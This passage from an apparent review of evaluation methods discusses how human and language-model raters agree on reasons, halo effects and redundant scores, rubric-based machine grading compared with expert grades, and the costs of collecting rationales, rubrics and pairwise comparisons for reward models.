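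Researchers can measure agreement between explanations by matching individual reasons, much as the Qwen team did to train its judges. Suppose one editor gives three reasons, another gives five, and two match. The second editor has given two of the first editor's three reasons (67%), and the first has given two of the second's five (40%). They share two of six different reasons (33%). A study should report which of these figures it uses, because someone who writes more will cover more of everyone else's reasons.

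Zaidan and colleagues' highlights show how large this effect can be. One annotator marked about 5 passages per review and another about 11. Of the first annotator's passages, 80% overlapped with something the second had marked, but only 40% of the second's overlapped with something the first had marked.

The rate at which reasons match also needs a correction for chance. If editors praise restraint in almost every note, two notes will often match even when the editors noticed different things. A researcher could estimate the chance rate by matching notes about unrelated scenes, then compare it with the rate for notes about the same scene.

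### The same verdict for different reasons

People who agree on a verdict may still disagree about the reasons. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators agreed on whether a review was positive or negative at least 92% of the time. On the reviews where two of them agreed, between 40% and 80% of the passages one marked as reasons overlapped with the other's. Some of that variation comes from how thorough each annotator was, but they also relied on, or at least pointed to, different parts of the review.

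*Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) studied this directly by asking people from different backgrounds to choose a label for each text and then mark the words that supported it. Annotators for earlier datasets usually received the correct label and marked only the evidence. That makes it impossible to tell whether they would have chosen the label themselves, and it may make their reasons look more alike than they are. *ER-Test* offers some support for this concern. The overlap between workers' evidence was 0.78 when they only marked evidence and 0.66 when they also chose the label.

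Suppose two editors both prefer Scene A, one because restraint suits this girl and the other because the scene is short. They might disagree if a neighbour told the story or if Scene B were half as long, but their verdicts on the original pair would give a reward model the same training data. Their notes would let a developer see the difference and decide whose standard to use.

### When agreement is misleading

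Raters can agree closely and still judge the wrong thing. If ten lawyers always picked the longer memo, they would agree perfectly, but their verdicts could still be poor. Yang and colleagues make this point about both rubrics and comparisons, since raters using either may settle on surface features only loosely related to quality.

In a pilot study by McDonnell and colleagues, crowd workers agreed with one another and with a researcher who judged the same pages independently, but not with the official judgments from an earlier evaluation project. The researcher studied the official judgments closely but never worked out why they differed. The earlier judges had recorded no reasons, so McDonnell and colleagues had to abandon that dataset for their main study. Recorded reasons might have shown that the two groups understood relevance differently, though they wouldn't have proved which group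 was right.

### Halo effects and duplicate scores

In a halo effect, a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities. An editor who loves Scene A may give it a 4 for clarity partly because it moved them. The four scores on the form then mostly repeat one overall impression, though they look like separate pieces of information. Yang and colleagues cite evidence of halo effects in rubric scoring, including for second-language writing.

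Scores from language models can overlap even more. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini score models' reasoning on four qualities. Faithfulness meant consistency without hidden shortcuts, coherence meant that one step followed from another, and utility meant that each step helped to solve the problem. These three correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98. Factuality, meaning that the reasoning stuck to the facts of the problem, correlated less with the others, at 0.35 to 0.61.

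At a correlation of 0.9, one score accounts for 81% of the variation in another, so a second score adds little information. Pathak and colleagues average all four scores, so the three that overlap get three-quarters of the weight, though they measure almost a single quality, and factuality gets one-quarter. Removing any one of the three made little difference to their results.

This may not be a halo effect, because coherent traces may also tend to be useful. A researcher could test this by damaging only one quality, for example by adding irrelevant but logical steps, and checking whether the scores for the others also fell. Agreement with people can't settle the question, since people's ratings show halo effects too. In a check with ten human annotators, the judge's scores were within one point of theirs 78% of the time, compared with the 52% expected from two people choosing at random from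 1 to 5. The correlation of 0.73 with human scores is better evidence that the judge measured something people also notice.

Scores don't have to overlap this much. Zou and Xu's judges scored the dialogues higher than the solo texts on naturalness but lower on information density. Separate requests and clearly different definitions probably both helped keep the scores distinct. A score that is redundant for most scenes may still be the only sign that a scene like the one in the kitchen needs a closer look.

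### Grading by machine

The low cost of machine grading is useful only if the grades resemble an expert's. Dev and colleagues compared the two on four sets of work that experts had already scored: school essays, answers to specialised biology questions, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, and attempts by AI agents to order DNA. They measured the average gap between the model's score and the experts', where 0.10 means a tenth of the scale.

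In the simplest method, the grader received the whole rubric in one prompt and gave one score. The researchers compared this with splitting up the grading. For essays and harmful requests, another model turned the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria. For the other two tasks, the grader checked each required item separately. The table shows the errors for GPT-4.1.

| Task | Whole rubric at once | Split up |
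|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 |

The differences for essays and biology are small enough to be due to chance. Checking one item at a time did help a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reducing its error on biology answers from 0.263 to 0.155. Weaker models may be less reliable at applying a long list of requirements at once, which could make separate checks worth their extra cost.

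A single overall rating also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. However, Dev and colleagues chose the weights for their split criteria using 85 artificial examples, and they suspect those weights didn't suit the real work. Dev and colleagues' comparison is therefore stronger evidence against their way of splitting a rubric than against expert-written lists of criteria in general.

Extra detail could also make grading less accurate. When a model added personas, rules and examples to the rubric for harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.436. An expert who adds criteria to a rubric should check that the grades improve.

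The study compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. Three administrative assistants each spent about five hours grading 47 essays, at a cost of $300 per person. GPT-4.1 graded the same number in 10 seconds for $0.19. In the researchers' most cautious analysis, the model's error was 3 percentage points lower than the assistants' on essays and about the same as that of three other non-experts on biology. Even if the non-experts were paid typical rates for online workers, the model would be about 400 times cheaper.

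The figures don't include the cost of the experts, whose scores the researchers needed to know that the model was accurate. A developer working in a new field would have to pay for such scores first. The tests also relied on July 2025 prices and on models that developers have since replaced, so newer models may well do better.

Machine grades can also differ a lot from experts' on subtler work. On the legal tasks in JudgmentBench, GPT-5.4's ranking of the three quality levels had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the lawyers' when both used rubrics, and 0.38 when both made comparisons. GPT-5.4 mini did better on comparisons, at 0.61. The rubric figure is low partly because the lawyers' own rubric scores were mostly noise and barely distinguished the levels, which limits how closely any grader could agree with them.

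### What limits each format

Finding someone who can question an expert well and judge when to stop is harder than paying for a small set of rationales. At $37.50 each, the 105 explanations in Zou and Xu's training experiment would cost about $3,900 before editing. Zou and Xu acknowledge that neither the number of conversations nor their length shows whether the questioner stopped at the right time. A developer who hires ten more pairs of questioners and experts therefore can't easily tell whether the new data is as good as the old. The need for skilled editors also limits scale, because they have to recognise which hesitations reflect reasoning and which are just part of speaking.

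Larger projects would also be expensive. Ye and Benton's smallest fine-tuning run on stories began with 3,000 assessments. If human experts had supplied them at $37.50 each, that batch would have cost $112,500, and each update of 1,500 another $56,250. Paying experts to write only short notes might cost much less, and Zou and Xu's own test gives little reason to think the notes would contain less reasoning.

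Rubrics need writers who understand both the field and how a model will interpret their criteria, and such people are scarce. The writing work grows with the number of different prompts, while the number of judge calls grows with the number of answers and, if the judge checks each criterion separately, with the length of the rubric. Checked this way, a million answers graded on 20 criteria would take 20 million calls, which may cost more than training a small model even at a fraction of a cent each.

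Comparisons take the least skill to collect, but a developer needs many of them. At $4 each, one expert verdict on each of the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference would cost about $162,000, and three per pair would cost about $486,000. The number of possible pairs also grows faster than the number of drafts. Ten drafts of a scene make 45 pairs, so comparing each pair once would cost $180, while scoring each draft separately would cost about $100 in total. Developers can skip most pairs and use a reward model to predict the rest, but the model will then make more mistakes on drafts unlike any the experts compared.
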